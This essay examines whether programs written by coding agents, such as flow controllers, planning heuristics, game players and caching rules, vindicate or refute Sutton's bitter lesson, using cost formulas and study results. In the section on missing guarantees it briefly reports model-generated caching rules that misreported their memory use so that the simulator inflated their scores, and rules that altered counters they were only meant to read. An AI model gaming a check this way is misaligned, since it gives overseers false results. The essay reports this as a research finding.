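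The best explicit controller for each problem was compared with the best of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The explicit controller won on eight problems, tied on two and lost on three. Its clearest win was in the turbulent channel, where it cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best trained network. Its short rule there is to compare the flow at each point on a wall with the average for that wall, push according to the difference, and smooth the result across neighbouring points.

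The falling-film controller shows what a coding agent can find without an expert. The sensors are upstream of the place where the waves have to be calm, so a controller that reacts at once acts at the wrong moment. The agent's program summarises the shape of the incoming wave in one number, *σ*, made from its average height, slope, curvature and last value. It then waits. Before some smoothing and limits, the command to the first jet at step *t* is

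*u*ₜ = −0.348 *σ*ₜ₋₁₁ + 0.026

The minus sign makes the jet oppose the wave. The delay of eleven steps, which the agent included without being told to, roughly matches the time the wave takes to arrive.

Garnier and colleagues discuss only one of the three losses in detail, the one on the easier version of the cylinder with jets. The other two appear only in their overall chart of normalised scores. In the cylinder task, the explicit controller scored −0.124, and a network trained with the SAC algorithm scored 0.0005. The controller still reduced drag a good deal compared with no control. Both the controller and the SAC network stayed stable when the researchers ran them for 400 steps instead of the usual 80, but a network trained with the PPO algorithm became unstable soon after step 80.

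A failed attempt to improve the losing controller casts more doubt on the third premise than the loss itself. The researchers gave the agent measurements from the whole flow instead of a limited set of sensors, and the best program it found scored −0.333, well below the original. They suggest that the extra information enlarged the space the agent had to search. Too many inputs can also hurt learned systems, but Sutton favors learning partly because it can find what matters in a large amount of raw data. On another problem, the agent did about as well with 48 measurements as with 192, while a trained network got steadily worse with fewer.

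These controllers vary in how much knowledge they contain. An engineer would recognise the delay in the falling-film rule but not the exact coefficients, which Garnier and colleagues warn against treating as a model of the physics. The cylinder controller that lost multiplies its measurements by what the paper's pseudocode calls a "learned vector". The fluid-mixing controller does not use its sensor readings and switches between two actions every four steps. All count as explicit because a person can read them, but some are closer to the output of a numerical search than to anything an expert might have said.

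### Planning heuristics written by language models

A similar result came from planning a year earlier. In classical planning, a program is given the starting state, the goal and the exact effect of every action, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Most planners search for this sequence using a heuristic function, which estimates how far each state is from the goal. Corrêa and colleagues asked language models to write such functions in Python. The prompt contained the rules of the domain, two example problems, sample heuristics for two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They sent the prompt 25 times for each domain, tested every resulting function on training problems and kept the best.

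The resulting rules look like ones a person might write. In one domain, an agent must walk down a corridor, pick up spanners and tighten nuts at the far end, using each spanner only once. DeepSeek R1's heuristic matches each loose nut with the nearest unused spanner and adds up the walking distances, with a large penalty if the spanners run out.

On 720 test problems, most of them much larger than the training problems, DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 373. The strongest learned heuristic solved 371, and the best of six general-purpose heuristics solved 324. R1's heuristics did this even though they ran in a slow Python planner intended for teaching, while the others ran in a fast planner written in C++. One of the general-purpose heuristics solved 295 problems in the fast planner and 243 in the slow one.

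But the tie with the learned method depends heavily on one domain, Transport, where the written heuristics solved 59 problems and the learned one solved 28. In the other seven domains combined, the learned heuristic led 343 to 314. The written heuristics also solved fewer problems than the best general-purpose heuristic in Floortile (4 of 90, against 14) and in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle (30 against 43).

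These systems also still search. The rules only tell the planner where to look first, so a bad rule slows the search but can't produce an invalid plan. The 2025 result therefore shows explicit knowledge working inside a general method. In a follow-up study, *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) removed most of the search. They asked the model for heuristics reliable enough that a planner could reach the goal by repeatedly moving to a state with a better score. A checker tested each heuristic on training problems. When it found a state from which no move improved the score, it stopped testing and sent that state back to the model as a counterexample.

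One of their repairs is an example of the maintenance Weng describes, done by the loop. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The model's first heuristic failed when two blocks each stood on the other's destination. It gave the starting position an estimate of 4 and the position after either possible first move an estimate of 5, so both moves seemed to lead away from the goal. After seeing counterexamples, the model rewrote the heuristic to count such cycles from the start. The estimate then began at 6 and fell to 5 after the first move.

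With these heuristics and no backtracking, the planner solved an average of 623 out of 900 test problems. The earlier method, with the same newer language model and a full search, solved 573. The new method needed about 3.4 attempts per domain instead of 25. In 2,700 test runs, the planner got stuck only once, and in its other failures it ran out of time. Sokoban remained hard, and the planner solved 30 of its 90 problems. Pereira and colleagues point out that the method loses its main advantage without a property that a program can check.

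Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, extended the idea to plans that must have the lowest possible cost. A heuristic for this purpose must never overestimate the remaining cost, which is hard to guarantee for arbitrary code. The researchers therefore had the model write a program that only chooses which parts of a problem to focus on, and used established methods that carry the guarantee to compute the estimates. These programs matched or beat the best baseline in four of seven domains.

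Together, the flow and planning studies make the third premise credible for problems with a simulator or an exact set of rules, but they don't show that it holds against the strongest learned systems. The flow study trained its networks using standard algorithms and a benchmark-sized amount of computation, and the learned planning heuristic uses classical statistical methods rather than a large network. The bitter lesson is mainly about general methods that get far more computation than that.

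### Whether explicit code makes Claude Code good

Marcus's claim about Claude Code is causal, so testing it requires changing the explicit code while keeping the model the same. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports such a test with Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks. In three runs with a recent release of Claude Code, the model passed 35 or 36 tasks. The researchers then removed the file-editing tools, so that the model had to edit through the command line. In another run they removed the command line instead, and in another they used a release from a year earlier, September 2025. The model passed between 34 and 37 tasks every time, and the older release changed only the cost.

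The version that leaked in March 2026 falls between the two releases in this test. A year of work on the explicit code made no measurable difference to how many of these tasks this model could do, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude Code is better because of that code. But with only 45 tasks, the test could have missed a real difference of several tasks. Every setting also kept some form of harness, with a loop that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The test shows that the details of the harness matter little, but a defender of Marcus can still say that having one matters a lot.

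*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes Claude Code as leading the model through set phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification. OpenAI's Codex originally let the model organise the work and relied on the operating system to keep it safe. Both do well on practical benchmarks, so neither design can explain their success. However, Codex has since gained a planning mode and defined roles for its sub-agents. Marcus could fairly point out that engineers who began with little explicit structure chose to add more.

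According to ayushjj's *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, Cherny said that building such structure around the model might extend its ability by 10 to 20% in some domain, or the team could just wait for the next model. The same summary mentions that the Claude Code team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. Cherny works for a company that sells models, and his figure is a rough impression rather than a measurement. Even so, he treats the explicit code as a useful but temporary addition, so he probably doesn't consider it the main source of the product's ability.

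### Whether the old approach is viable again

Critics of Marcus object that a model calling code is ordinary software. In *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, Marcus described the harness as "really symbolic AI", citing loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. By that standard, nearly every program contains symbolic AI. A reader pointed out under Marcus's post that OpenAI was already checking GPT-3's output for forbidden content with simple string matching. If that counts, the field never left the neurosymbolic approach and so can't have returned to it. Belle and Marcus (2026) themselves call the approach a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

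Marcus's best answer is that he is disputing the claim that scaling is all you need. If a model needs a conventional program to do exact work before people can rely on it, then scaling was not enough, even if that program is ordinary software. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that at least some of Claude Code's capabilities come from the harness and not from the model. Marcus is right about this, but the scaling claim is the "hard" reading of the bitter lesson, which Rogers separates from Sutton's history, and Sutton's own examples never supported that reading.

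Marcus also has better evidence than print.ts. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack piece by piece. They compared robot-control models that turn images and instructions directly into actions with a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Here the symbolic part causes the difference. Marcus acknowledges that the system is purpose-built and that he would prefer a general one that could work out what each situation requires. The Tower of Hanoi also suits a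 planner unusually well, because a few exact rules describe it completely.

Even this doesn't quite establish the fourth step, because the bitter lesson is about domain knowledge, which is different from symbols. Deep Blue's search was entirely symbolic, and Sutton counts it among the winning methods because the same kind of search works in many games and improves with faster hardware. A planner is general in the same way. Most of Claude Code's explicit structure concerns how to run tools and organise work, whatever the software is for. So Marcus can be right that symbolic methods matter even if knowledge engineering hasn't returned. Weng's Breakout rules and the spanner heuristic are better evidence for a return, since they would be useless outside their own domains.

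Another objection is that the model that wrote those rules is a product of scale. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, heuristics from DeepSeek R1 solved 373 problems. With the same prompts and planner, heuristics from a much smaller model trained to imitate R1 solved 214, fewer than a standard general-purpose heuristic in that planner. The method became competitive only with a large model. Those who think knowledge engineering has returned can answer that it doesn't matter who or what wrote the rules. Human engineers also got their abilities from a long process of learning, and nobody concludes that MYCIN's rules were a success of machine learning. This seems right about the finished program. Like any other set of rules, it is readable, takes little compute to run, and is unreliable outside the cases it covers.

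The case is less convincing about the approach. Sutton's advice was about where researchers should put their effort, and in these studies very little of it went into writing down domain knowledge. The researchers built simulators, scoring rules and checkers, and a general model did the rest. Nothing in the results suggests that a laboratory would now benefit from hiring experts and interviewing them about fluids or spanners.

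It is also still unclear whether explicit rules stay ahead as computation increases. In Weng's unattended Atari runs, the explicit programs led after a million steps and trailed slightly after ten million, which is the pattern Sutton describes. The flow study compared the two approaches only at a fixed budget. An engineer with a slow simulator may have no more than that budget, and explicit rules are then a sensible choice even if they would fall behind with a hundred times more computation.

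## The case that specialist systems are compiled outputs of a general learner

People who see specialist systems as compiled outputs of a general learner can accept nearly everything in the case for knowledge engineering, including the explicit rules in Weng's Breakout program, but they give the credit to the general model and its search. Calling the systems "compiled" is also a more specific claim, which the experiments can test because compilation has an exact meaning in computer science.

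### Compilation and partial evaluation

A compiler translates a program once, while an interpreter works through the original text every time the program runs. The University of Texas at Austin's *Partial Evaluation* gives the rule of thumb that an interpreted program takes ten times as long to run as the equivalent compiled one.

Partial evaluation is related to compilation but fits machine-built specialists more closely. It fixes some of a general program's inputs to produce a faster, narrower program. *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* (Jones, Gomard and Sestoft, 1993) describes a program with two inputs, the first of which is known in advance. A partial evaluator does the work that depends on the first input alone and writes out a "residual program" that needs only the second.

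Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College use a function that raises a number *x* to the power *n*. If *n* is 0, the function returns 1. Otherwise it multiplies *x* by the result of calling itself with *n* − 1. To cube a number this way, the machine must test *n*, subtract one and start again, and it repeats all of this for every new *x*. A partial evaluator that knows *n* is 3 can do the testing and subtracting once, which leaves

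cube(*x*) = *x* · *x* · *x*

The new program can't compute a fourth power, but for cubes it gives the same answers with less work. Consel and Danvy (1993), in *Tutorial Notes on Partial Evaluation*, state this as a general requirement. If *P* is the general program, *s* the fixed part of its input and *d* the part that varies, then the residual program *P*ₛ must satisfy

*P*ₛ(*d*) = *P*(*s*, *d*)

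for every *d*, provided both programs finish.

The gain in speed is often modest. The University of Washington's *Partial evaluation, program specialization, run-time compilation* lists a program for drawing realistic scenes that ran 1.5 to 3 times faster after specialisation to one scene. Occasionally the result looks like a new algorithm. Consel and Danvy describe a naive program that searches a text for a given string. After a failed match it moves along one letter and starts again, so its running time can grow with the square of the input's length. But a partial match reveals some of the text's letters, so a partial evaluator given the string can work out beforehand what to do next. The residual program is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds exactly the same matches as the naive program, but in time that grows only in proportion to the input's length.

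For machine-built specialists, the general program is the general model, the fixed input is the task with its instructions and rules, the varying input is each new board position or customer request, and the residual program is the specialist. The comparison is attractive because a model used directly processes the same instructions with every request and repeats much of the same work. In Consel and Danvy's opening example, a function that prints formatted text likewise interprets its template on every call, until a partial evaluator specialises it to one template and no trace of the template remains.

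### The discoverer and the discovery

The bitter lesson is about methods, and under the compiled-output reading, the method is whatever finds the knowledge. In these experiments, a general model finds it by writing and testing programs, and the specialist stores the result. A specialist's success should therefore be credited to a general method.

A distinction at the end of Sutton's essay supports this. He wants agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. He accepts that a complex world has to be approximated, but wants the approximations found "by our methods, not by us." The loop breaker in Weng's Breakout program would have gone against this advice if Weng had thought of it, but Codex found it, so it came from a method. The finished program discovers nothing, and taken alone it is the sort of agent Sutton warns against. Whether the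 work follows his advice depends on whether "the agent" means the program or the program together with Codex.

One reason to include Codex is that it is much harder to replace than the programs it builds. If someone deleted the 13 flow controllers from the study by Garnier and colleagues, an agent could probably produce similar ones for about twelve dollars each in model charges, plus the cost of the simulations. Without the agent, nobody could cheaply adapt the 13 existing controllers to a new flow.

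As it stands, though, the argument is too broad. It would also count MYCIN as a compiled output of general learning, since MYCIN's rules stored what doctors had learned. To exclude MYCIN, the argument needs the further premise that the learner runs on computation. Faster hardware did not help a doctor discover more in an hour, but cheaper computation lets a coding agent make more attempts for the same money. The premise also makes the argument testable, because it would count against the argument if extra computation or stronger builders made no difference to the specialist systems.

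### When building a specialist pays

A supporter of this reading also has to explain why anyone would want a narrow program when a general model is available. The explanation is cost. Let *B* be the cost of building the specialist, *c* the cost of each direct use of the general model, and *e* the cost of each use of the specialist. After *N* uses, the general model has cost *cN* and the specialist *B* + *eN*. The two are equal when

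*N* = *B* / (*c* − *e*)

and beyond that point the specialist is cheaper. Sometimes both options are available for the same job. In the system described in *Building an internal agent*, a language model coordinates the tools by default, and a change in the configuration lets a script do it instead.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, measured this token use on 400 plain-language requests that each required the system to choose the right software function and fill in its parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 used 552 tokens to answer a request directly. It used 9,600 tokens to write a program for the job, and the program then ran without a model. The two totals are therefore equal at *N* = 9,600 / 552, or about 17 uses. Over 1,000 uses, answering directly would take 552,000 tokens, about 57 times the 9,600 needed for the program.

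Five of the paper's nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, which has a commercial interest in the approach, so the assumptions deserve a closer look. The paper counts 16 failed compilations out of 400, which implies one compilation for each request. The figure for 1,000 uses therefore comes from multiplication and doesn't show that one program can handle 1,000 different requests. Counting tokens also ignores that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens in the paper's own price list. The break-even point would be 87 uses if building the program used only output tokens and direct use of the model used only input tokens, and below four in the opposite case. Finally, the 9,600 tokens leave out the human work of writing a structured specification of the workflow, supplying tested templates and preparing correct outputs to check against. These objections don't change the conclusion for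 a job that runs a million times a month, but they could easily change it for one that runs fifty times.

The formula also holds only if the specialist does the job equally well. Trooskens and colleagues tried a second task, extracting information from 5,680 invoices with poor scans and hundreds of layouts. Code that relied on text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right, compared with 80.0% for the model. The code was thousands of times faster, but if mistakes are expensive, their cost belongs in *e* and the saving disappears. The version that matched the model's 80.0% was a harness in which fixed code ran the workflow and called the general model to read the fields, so *e* is far from zero.

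Tasks also change. Suppose the specialist needs rebuilding after every *M* uses on average, at a cost of *R* each time. Spread over the uses, this adds *R*/*M* to the cost of each one, and the break-even point becomes

*N* = *B* / (*c* − *e* − *R*/*M*)

If the bottom line is zero or negative, building the specialist never saves tokens overall. The table shows the results for the function-calling figures if every change requires a complete rebuild, which uses another 9,600 tokens.

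| Uses between changes | Rebuilding cost per use, in tokens | Uses before building pays |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18 |
| 100 | 96 | 21 |
| 50 | 192 | 27 |
| 20 | 480 | 133 |
| 17 | 565 | never |

Rebuilding matters little until the interval between changes falls close to the original break-even point, where its effect becomes very large. A repair can take much less work than a new build, as when the agent in the flow study adapted its falling-film controller by changing four constants. When a repair is enough, the specialist remains worthwhile under more frequent changes than the table suggests.

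If the same model builds the specialist and does the job directly, the price of computation doesn't affect how soon the specialist starts saving money. A tenfold fall in the price of tokens divides both *B* and *c* by ten, so the break-even point stays at 17 uses, although each specialist saves less than before. So cheaper computation, which in Sutton's history worked against hand-built systems, does not by itself work against machine-built ones.

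Some decisions are too frequent for a general model to make at any likely price. For example, a cache stores recently used data for quick access, and when it is full, a rule determines which object to remove. In *VULCAN*, a computer-systems conference paper, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had language models write such rules. During the search for a good rule, each candidate had 100 seconds to handle a million requests. In the function-calling study, a direct call to the model typically took about two seconds, so a million calls in sequence would take about 23 days.

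Caching also shows why a narrow system can be worth paying for. Dwivedula and colleagues ran 17 existing caching algorithms on records of data requests from 106 customers of a storage service, and no algorithm was the best for even half of them. They then generated 32 rules, each for a particular workload, cache size and treatment of object sizes. The model calls cost $272 in total, or $8.50 per rule. Two of the rules beat all nine established algorithms they were compared with, and 13 ranked in the top three. With those odds, a rule might well be worth $8.50 to generate, though hardly worth weeks of an engineer's time.

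In another test, the generated program decided when a cloud-computing job should use cheap machines that the provider can withdraw at any moment. It cost $11 to build. In simulation, it saved $2.81 more per job than the best program from a search without Vulcan's restrictions, so it would repay its cost after four jobs. Dwivedula and colleagues don't say what should trigger a new build when workloads shift, so they know hardly anything about *M* in the formula, though they know *B* quite well.

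### Specialists that outplay their builders

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) found that programs written by a general model can outperform the model itself. A partial evaluator, by contrast, makes a program faster without changing its answers, so a specialist built that way could be cheaper to run than the model that wrote it, but the model would do just as well given enough time. The team, at Google DeepMind, had Gemini-2.5-Flash write programs to play text versions of 16 one-player games. The programs averaged a reward of 0.870 out of a maximum of 1, while Flash averaged 0.673 when it chose every move itself. The larger Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 0.707, and GPT-5.2-High (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set to reason at length) averaged 0.844. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026), a set of slides by one of the same researchers, reports 0.833 for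 the newer Gemini-3-Flash.

Flash did not write these programs in one attempt. Each program had a function that proposed a move and another that checked whether a move was legal. The researchers ran it in the game, collected its errors and gave them to Flash for a revision. They kept the versions in a tree and used a search method to decide which one to revise next, sometimes improving the best so far and sometimes trying a less explored one. A version that made an illegal move scored 0. Any other version scored

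*H* = 0.5 + 0.5*r*

where *r* is the reward at the end of the game. The search could run for 256 rounds and took 89.4 on average. The final programs had an average *H* of 0.939, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.88. This is close to the 0.870 they earned in the evaluation, so there is little sign that the search had merely fitted them to the games it used.

Lou and colleagues also tested a halfway version in which Flash still chose the moves and the generated code only rejected illegal ones. The results for six of the games show where the programs did and did not gain.

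| Game | Flash | Flash with move checker | GPT-5.2-High | Program written by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 0.215 | 0.308 | 0.745 | 0.912 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.597 |
| Peg Jump | 0.325 | 0.782 | 0.429 | 1.000 |
| Minesweeper | 0.637 | 0.686 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.410 |
| Bandit | 0.398 | 0.208 | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Average of all 16 games | 0.673 | 0.745 | 0.844 | 0.870 |

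The program's lead over GPT-5.2-High is fragile. It comes entirely from 2048, Fifteen Puzzle and Peg Jump, and GPT-5.2-High played each game only five times. GPT-5.2-High did better in five other games and tied in eight. The comparison that matters for the analogy is with Flash, the model that wrote the program. The program's lead over Flash is much larger, and it scored at least as well as Flash in every game.

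Part of this lead comes from avoiding illegal moves. Only 68% of Flash's moves in Peg Jump were legal, and the move checker alone raised its reward from 0.325 to 0.782. But in the game 2048, nearly 97% of Flash's moves were already legal, and the checker helped only a little. GPT-5.2-High made no illegal moves in Fifteen Puzzle and still scored 0.183, so legality can't be the whole explanation.

Code also applies a rule every time, while a model that plays move by move can overlook it. The Minesweeper program checks every number on the board. If the mines it has already located next to a number add up to that number, it marks the remaining neighbours as safe. It compares overlapping clues in a similar way and repeats the process until it can deduce nothing new. Flash could evidently state these rules, because it wrote them into the program, but it scored 0.637 when playing directly, against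 0.940 for the program. This part of the surplus looks a good deal like compilation, because the program more reliably applies knowledge that was already in the model.

Search and feedback probably explain much of the rest. Lou and colleagues had removed the lists of legal moves some games normally display, so the programs had to work out which moves were legal from the rules and the game's responses. For the 32 games used in the main tests, the search needed 14.5 rounds on average to produce a program that made only legal moves, and for chess it needed 64. So Flash's early drafts were often wrong about the rules, and the search used the game's responses to correct them. The cleanest test would compare the final programs with Flash's first drafts, and with Flash playing directly after reading the same records of failed attempts. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 0.197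 surplus came from feedback and how much from reliable execution.

More computation also helps general models when they are used directly. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.635 without extended reasoning and 0.844 with it, a slightly larger gain than Flash achieved by writing programs. But GPT-5.2-High has to reason again in every game, and testing GPT-5.2 in both settings cost about $640 for 240 games. The programs cost almost nothing to run, although this excludes the cost of the search that produced them. The compiled-output reading's main economic claim is that the computation can be done once, in advance, and this part of the reading holds up.

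The equation would require the program to make the moves that Flash would have made, so the program would earn 0.673. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich separates learning systems that only become more efficient from systems whose knowledge changes. Partial evaluation is of the first kind. The Minesweeper deductions could be too, since they follow from the rules of the game. The falling-film controller is different because its agent found the right delay by trial in a simulator, so the program contains information from outside the model.

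A defender can make the equation hold by redefining the general program *P* as the entire build procedure, including the model, the search and the game environment. Given a game and a position, this *P* would write a player from scratch and then run it to get a move. Keeping the finished player avoids writing it again, and the equation now holds apart from the randomness in each build. But the "general learner" is then the whole procedure, and the model is only one part of it, which is a substantial change for anyone who wanted to judge the learner by how well the model performs when used directly.

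It is a smaller change for Sutton's argument, because search and learning from feedback are the general methods he recommends. "Trained" may describe these specialists better than "compiled". Nobody expects AlphaZero's learning algorithm to play chess as well as the network it produces, or takes the network's superiority as evidence against the algorithm. Murphy's slides call the game-playing program a "distilled harness". Lou and colleagues hope eventually to put the skill of these programs back into the base model, so that the system can keep improving itself. That plan makes sense only if the programs contain something the base model lacks, whereas a true residual program could add nothing to the original except speed.

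The compiler analogy is more useful for predicting which tasks will yield good specialists. Consel and Danvy observe that a program specialises well when it processes the fixed part of its input independently of the part that varies. In Fifteen Puzzle the rules never change, so a search can settle most of the strategy in advance. In a two-player game, much depends on what the opponent does. Murphy therefore thinks that fixed code suits simple environments, while strategic play needs reasoning or search during the game. For two-player games, Lou and colleagues had Flash choose the moves and used code only to check them, which won 56.3% of matches against Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38.2%. The invoices follow the same pattern, because much of what matters about an invoice is unknown until it arrives.

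### The missing guarantee

Because a correct compiler preserves meaning, programmers can ignore its output. They work on the source and can regenerate the compiled file whenever they need it. tianpan.co's *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive* argues that none of this carries over to language models. A compiler's input is in a formal language with an unambiguous grammar, and two engineers who compile the same source get the same file. A prompt has no formal grammar, and the same prompt may produce noticeably different code three months later. So a team has to review and maintain the generated code, and the prompt is closer to a memo. The post suggests thinking of the model as a fast junior engineer with patchy knowledge of the project.

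Repeatability seems less important than a definition of correctness. Two different programs can both be correct, and a compiler that chose between them at random would be odd but safe. But a prompt in English doesn't fully define "correct". In the experiments with games and simulators, the scoring script mostly defines it. A team that kept the game and the scoring script could discard a game-playing program and build another. The new program would resemble the old one only in what the score measures, which can leave out a lot.

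Before designing Vulcan, Dwivedula and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 write caching rules with few restrictions, and a fifty-round search kept improving them. Each rule needs memory for its own records about each object, and the simulator relied on the rule to report how much. Several of the generated rules, including the best-scoring one, reported 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let them store more than the cache could hold, which inflated their scores. A search that selects for high scores will favour errors of this kind. After the researchers corrected the errors by hand, the best rule improved on the simplest method, which removes the oldest object first, by 1.2% to 13.7%.

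Claude Code, a coding agent, also attempted the job ten separate times. Four of the ten resulting rules changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. Another problem was a bug that released the same piece of memory twice. The tests never triggered this bug, so a builder that relied on tests alone would have delivered the rule as finished.

Tests can also pass a program that runs without errors but gives the wrong answer. All 400 programs in the function-calling study passed the syntax and execution checks, and the 16 failures appeared only when the researchers compared the outputs with known correct answers. When Flash's Minesweeper program has to guess, it estimates the risk as if the board had ten mines, the number Flash used as the standard for an eight-by-eight board. On a board with a different number, the program would still make legal moves, but some of its guesses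 would be worse.

Vulcan restores part of the guarantee by limiting what the model can write. The model supplies only a small function that either ranks candidates, such as the objects in a cache, or calculates a single number. Trusted code written by people collects the data and carries out the decision. The function must be written in Anvil, a restricted language without pointers, recursion or unlimited loops. Any valid Anvil program will therefore finish and can't corrupt memory, provided the trusted code it calls is also safe. A conventional translator then turns the function into C, so the system contains a real compiler, which runs only after the model has finished.

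The restrictions reduced performance surprisingly little. In the simpler version of the cloud-scheduling task, Vulcan's program saved 1.7 times as much as the best one from the unrestricted search. In a harder version with several regions, it saved about 7% less. Anvil guarantees that a rule is safe, but a safe rule can still perform poorly. One generated rule for moving data between fast and slow memory reached only 96% of the performance of an established human design, even on the workload the search had built it for.

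## Whose knowledge a machine-built specialist contains

Both readings assume that we can say where the knowledge in a specialist system came from. One possible source is the enormous amount of human writing the general model was trained on, any of which it can use when it builds the specialist. A second is the feedback it gets from scores, logs and failed tests during the build, which may contain facts nobody has ever written down. A third is the instructions from the people who set the task, which include the rules, the score to maximise, any hints and any limits on what the program may do.

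Some specialists draw almost entirely on one source. The question-answering table in Ok and Lee's experiment consists of facts that language models had learned from text, such as that birds have hollow bones. Codex presumably found its exact route of 86 macro-actions through Montezuma's Revenge by trying moves. Most specialists combine sources. For the Ant controller, for example, Codex chose a textbook method, model predictive control, and then tuned it by experiment.

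### Bayesian inference in a cooking game

The sources of a specialist's knowledge can be closely mixed, as they are in one program from a November 2026 study. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for cooperative games. One game was Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen. In some layouts, only one player can see the customer's order, and the other has to do the cooking. The informed player can signal by placing objects on three counters, but the rules don't define what any arrangement means.

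GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote a program for the informed player that handles this with Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The program keeps a list of ways in which the cook might interpret the signals and a probability *b*(*m*) for each interpretation *m*. When the cook answers a signal by starting a dish with ingredient *a*, the program updates the probabilities:

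*b*′(*m*) ∝ [0.85 *b*(*m*) + 0.15 *p*(*m*)] × *ℓ*(*a* | *m*)

Here *p*(*m*) is the probability the program started with. The factor *ℓ* is 0.98 if interpretation *m* predicts the ingredient the cook chose, 0.02 if it predicts the other one, and 0.35 if it predicts no response. One observation therefore multiplies the odds of a correct interpretation against a wrong one by 49. Mixing in some of *p*(*m*) makes the program gradually forget old evidence, in case the cook starts interpreting the signals differently. The program then sends the signal with the highest expected score, counting 1 for the right dish, −1 for the wrong one and −0.25 for no response, with small adjustments for simplicity.

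Bayes's rule dates from the eighteenth century, and it must have appeared many times in the model's training data. The instructions didn't mention it, but they came close to describing the problem that Bayesian inference solves. They told the agent that its partner would be an independently written program, that it should not assume a shared convention, and that it should coordinate "from locally observable evidence". Feedback came from test games in which the program played with a copy of itself. These games could expose a bug or a bad threshold, but not how an unfamiliar partner would interpret a signal. The code doesn't show whether numbers such as 0.98 came from testing or were reasonable guesses. The program forms its beliefs about a particular cook during play, so they don't come from the training data, the instructions or the test games.

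The agents' experiment records show more of what feedback contributed. On the same layout, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several partners to test its program against. Some could not read the program's signal, so the model added a rule that switches to another signal when the cook leaves the pot empty or starts with the wrong ingredient. It then checked that partners playing at half speed didn't trigger harmful switches. The model could have learned from text to test against awkward cases, which is ordinary engineering practice, but it had to run the games to find out which partners would fail.

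Nobody could say what percentage of such a program came from each source, because the parts depend on one another. Researchers can still remove one source and measure how much worse the result gets.

### Rogers and Sutton on language models

In the 2019 essay, Sutton warns researchers against relying on "their human knowledge of the domain". Rogers argues that this wording covers what researchers build into a system by hand but not the human knowledge in its training data. On this argument, language models work because of the scale of that data, not just computation.

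The essay's examples of chess and Go obscure the difference, because a program can generate any number of games, choose which positions to learn from, and get equally reliable information from all of them. Text has to be written by people first, so researchers must train on what exists, and its quality depends on why people wrote it. Text generated by a model still depends on people, since that model learned from them too. In slides for a 2026 conference, Rogers allows that such text can teach a model the form of a summary, but not supply new facts to put in it. Rogers also compares choosing training data to suit particular benchmarks with the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand.

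Sutton largely agrees. He told Patel in 2025 that language models are a way of using massive computation, but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He mainly objects that a language model learns what a person would say and has no goal of its own, so no outcome can show that it was wrong.

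By 2026 Sutton's verdict was more mixed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company the two men had founded, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They allowed an enormous increase in useful computation, but the internet they learn from is finite, and the world is far bigger than anything stored on it. Sutton called relying on synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed said human experts remain the bottleneck because they still have to decide which synthetic data is good.

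Patel had also asked Sutton whether, if AI researchers could multiply as fast as computation grows, it would make sense to have them write old-fashioned, hand-crafted solutions. Such solutions would be very close to machine-built specialists. Sutton was doubtful. He said the knowledge these researchers passed on would not be superhuman unless they already were, and that AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge. But he also called the bitter lesson an observation about one period of history, which "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

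His doubt applies best to a specialist that only records what its builder knew, and less well to the game-playing programs that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote, which beat Flash itself after many rounds of feedback.

### Knowledge engineering at one remove

If Rogers and Sutton are right, a machine-built specialist may be an indirect form of human knowledge engineering. People wrote the knowledge down, training collected it, and a coding agent picked out what one task needed. Neither reading describes this quite correctly. Supporters of the knowledge-engineering reading are right that the finished program relies on explicit knowledge, but the machine got past the old bottleneck by learning from books, papers and code that experts had spent centuries writing for other purposes. A general method did produce the program, as supporters of the compiled-output reading say, but they credit that method with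 some discoveries that people made long before.

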